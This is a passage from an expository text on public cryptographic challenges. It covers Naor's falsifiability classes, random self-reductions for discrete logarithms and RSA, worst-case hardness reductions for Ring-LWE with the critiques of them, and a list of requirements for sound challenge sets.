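| Efficiently falsifiable | A short puzzle with an answer that is quick to check | Factoring |
| Falsifiable | A list of puzzles whose length grows with 1/ε | RSA |
| Somewhat falsifiable | Running the attacker's program | Difference RSA |
| None of these | No known test | Knowledge of exponent |

Naor found a way to make one short factoring puzzle cover millions of numbers. The publisher announces a random hash function h and a random value c, and the solver may factor any N that is a product of two primes of the right size and satisfies h(N) = c. Enough numbers match c that the solver can expect to find an easy one if easy ones exist at the rate in question. But matches are still so rare that nobody could find one by multiplying primes. The publisher doesn't need to know a solution, which removes the risk of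 a leak.

The RSA assumption is that nobody can find a number a for which a^e leaves a given remainder s modulo N. The hash trick fails here because a correct value of a doesn't show that N was a product of two large primes, so a solver could choose a matching N that is easy for some other reason. So the publisher has to list about a million specific keys and accept an answer for any of them.

In Difference RSA, the attacker looks for two numbers whose e-th powers differ by a given amount modulo N. The attacker may first ask for many other such pairs, choosing one number in each. The publisher cannot print the replies in advance because they depend on the requests. Somebody has to run the attacker's program and answer its requests, as CryptanalysisBench does. Naor also placed the security of signature schemes and of ciphers such as AES in this class, at least until someone finds a better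 test.

Given two numbers g and h, anyone can choose a z and calculate the pair g^z and h^z modulo a prime. The knowledge-of-exponent assumption is that an attacker can't produce such a pair any other way, and so must know z. More precisely, for every program that outputs such a pair, a similar program could also output z. To refute the assumption, a critic would have to show that no similar program exists for some program that outputs these pairs, which no puzzle can establish.

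The official Ring-LWE challenges ask solvers to find the secret, and solvers can check their own answers. Many encryption schemes need a stronger assumption, that nobody can distinguish the equations from random numbers. Crockett and Peikert decided that a challenge for this *decision* version would be impractical, because demonstrating a small advantage over guessing can take thousands of instances and the publisher has to keep the answers secret and grade honestly. They considered the search puzzles a reasonable substitute because the known attacks on the decision version either find the secret or could do so with little extra work.

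Naor acknowledged that his classes don't reflect how long people have tried to break an assumption. AES has a better record than many assumptions that are easier to test.

### From random instances to all instances

A solver who succeeds on random instances may or may not be able to solve a particular one. For discrete logarithms modulo a fixed prime, the solver always can. Suppose someone wants to find x for which 5^x leaves remainder 17 modulo 23, but their program cannot handle 17. They can multiply 17 by 5³, which is 10 modulo 23:

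$$17 \cdot 5^{3} \equiv 17 \cdot 10 = 170 \equiv 9 \pmod{23}.$$

If the program can handle 9, it reports that 9 = 5^10. Since multiplying by 5³ added 3 to the exponent, x must be 10 − 3 = 7.

This is a *random self-reduction*. Multiplying by 5^r for a random r turns any instance into a uniformly random one, and subtracting r from its answer gives the original answer. If a program works on only one in a thousand inputs, its user can keep trying new values of r and checking the results. The chance that 5,000 attempts all fail is about 0.7 percent. No instance modulo that prime can therefore be much harder than the average one, and a program with a modest success rate on random inputs can be used to solve any of them. Solving a few random instances is one convincing way to demonstrate such a break.

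The reduction never changes the prime, so it doesn't carry over to other primes, as the trapdoored ones showed.

RSA with a fixed key has the same property. Suppose we want the fifth root of 32 modulo 91. Multiplying 32 by 3⁵ gives 41. If a program finds that the fifth root of 41 is 6, dividing 6 by 3 gives 2, the fifth root of 32. An attack that works on a small share of messages under one key can therefore be extended to all messages under that key, but not to other keys.

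Nobody knows a comparable reduction for factoring. It would have to turn a given N into a random product of two primes of the same size, and the new factors would have to reveal the old ones. Multiplying N by something else only produces a longer number with more factors. Some moduli may therefore be easy to factor and others of the same length hard, even if everyone who generated them followed the rules. Factoring one modulus is weaker evidence about other moduli than computing one discrete logarithm is about others modulo the same prime, unless the solver reveals a method that clearly works in general.

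### What lattice reductions add

Lattice problems have a different kind of reduction, from the hardest instances of one problem to random instances of another. Peikert (2016), in *How (Not) to Instantiate Ring-LWE*, summarizes the theorem for Ring-LWE. Breaking certain versions is at least as hard as using a quantum computer to find approximately shortest vectors in any *ideal lattice* of the ring. (The ring is the system of polynomials with its multiplication rule, and an ideal lattice is one whose points stay in the lattice when multiplied by any element of the ring.)

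This is a *worst-case to average-case reduction*. If no efficient quantum algorithm can solve the hardest ideal lattices, then random Ring-LWE instances of those versions must be hard too. Unlike factoring, these versions therefore offer assurance that a key generator that follows the rules won't keep producing keys with some undiscovered weakness, because an attack on even a modest share of its keys would also solve the hardest lattices.

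The theorem has conditions, and some Ring-LWE instances outside them are easy. In *Provably weak instances of Ring-LWE*, Elias, Lauter and colleagues (2015) constructed a family of rings with an efficient attack, whose running time grows only in proportion to the modulus. Peikert replied that the theorems did not cover the broken instances and that nobody had proposed them for cryptography. A challenge using one of these rings could be generated with perfect randomness and still be weak.

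But most schemes in use also fall outside the theorem. Crockett and Peikert wrote that almost every earlier implementation had used considerably smaller dimensions and errors than the theorems alone would recommend. Their widest error setting satisfies the theorem's condition on errors, but the dimension may still be too small for the theorem to guarantee anything useful. People therefore choose practical key sizes based on the record of failed attacks, as they do for RSA.

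Bernstein (2016), in *ideal-svp attacks?*, objected to the claim by Ring-LWE's inventors that Ring-LWE had "very strong hardness guarantees". One of his reasons was that the theorem concerns finding the secret, while encryption needs the decision version to be hard. Connecting the two versions takes a further reduction, which weakens the guarantee at any given size. The theorem also doesn't establish that ideal-lattice problems are hard, and the quantum algorithm of November 2026 has since reduced confidence in structured lattices generally.

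The converse of the theorem is unknown. No one knows how to solve Ring-LWE even given a way to quickly find the shortest vector in any ideal lattice. If problems on ideal lattices turned out to be easy, Ring-LWE would lose its theoretical support but would not necessarily be broken.

### Requirements for a sound challenge

The Ring-LWE set and others like it suggest what a publisher should do so that people can interpret a solution:

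1. Generate the instances by a public procedure, and give evidence of having followed it. Ordinary programming tools are not always good enough. A website with challenges for code-based cryptography, *Syndrome Decoding in the Quasi-cyclic Setting*, carries a 2019 note thanking Taylor Campbell for pointing out that Python's standard random number generator had weakened its puzzles.

2. Make sure that every puzzle has a solution that anyone can check, and that nobody has it in advance. Cut-and-choose provides good evidence of the first and no evidence of the second. Joint generation by several parties does the reverse, so a careful publisher could combine them.

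3. Let other people generate new instances. Hackage's *rlwe-challenges* offers the program that Crockett and Peikert used, and anyone who doubts a claimed break can use it to produce puzzles that the solver has never seen.

4. Offer a range of sizes, publish the expected cost of each beforehand, and change one parameter at a time to help locate any weakness.

5. Include a solved example. *Public Challenges for Fully-Homomorphic Encryption*, a set for a method of computing on encrypted data, provides a toy puzzle in dimension 512 together with its answer, so that people can test their attacks before trying dimensions from 2,048 to 32,768. An attack should also fail where it has no right to succeed, as Lelli's did not when random numbers replaced the quantum computer. For Ring-LWE, a list of purely random numbers would serve this purpose, provided that the publisher labels it as unsolvable.

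6. Require solvers to submit their method and an account of the computing resources they used, as Microsoft did for the SIKE challenges.
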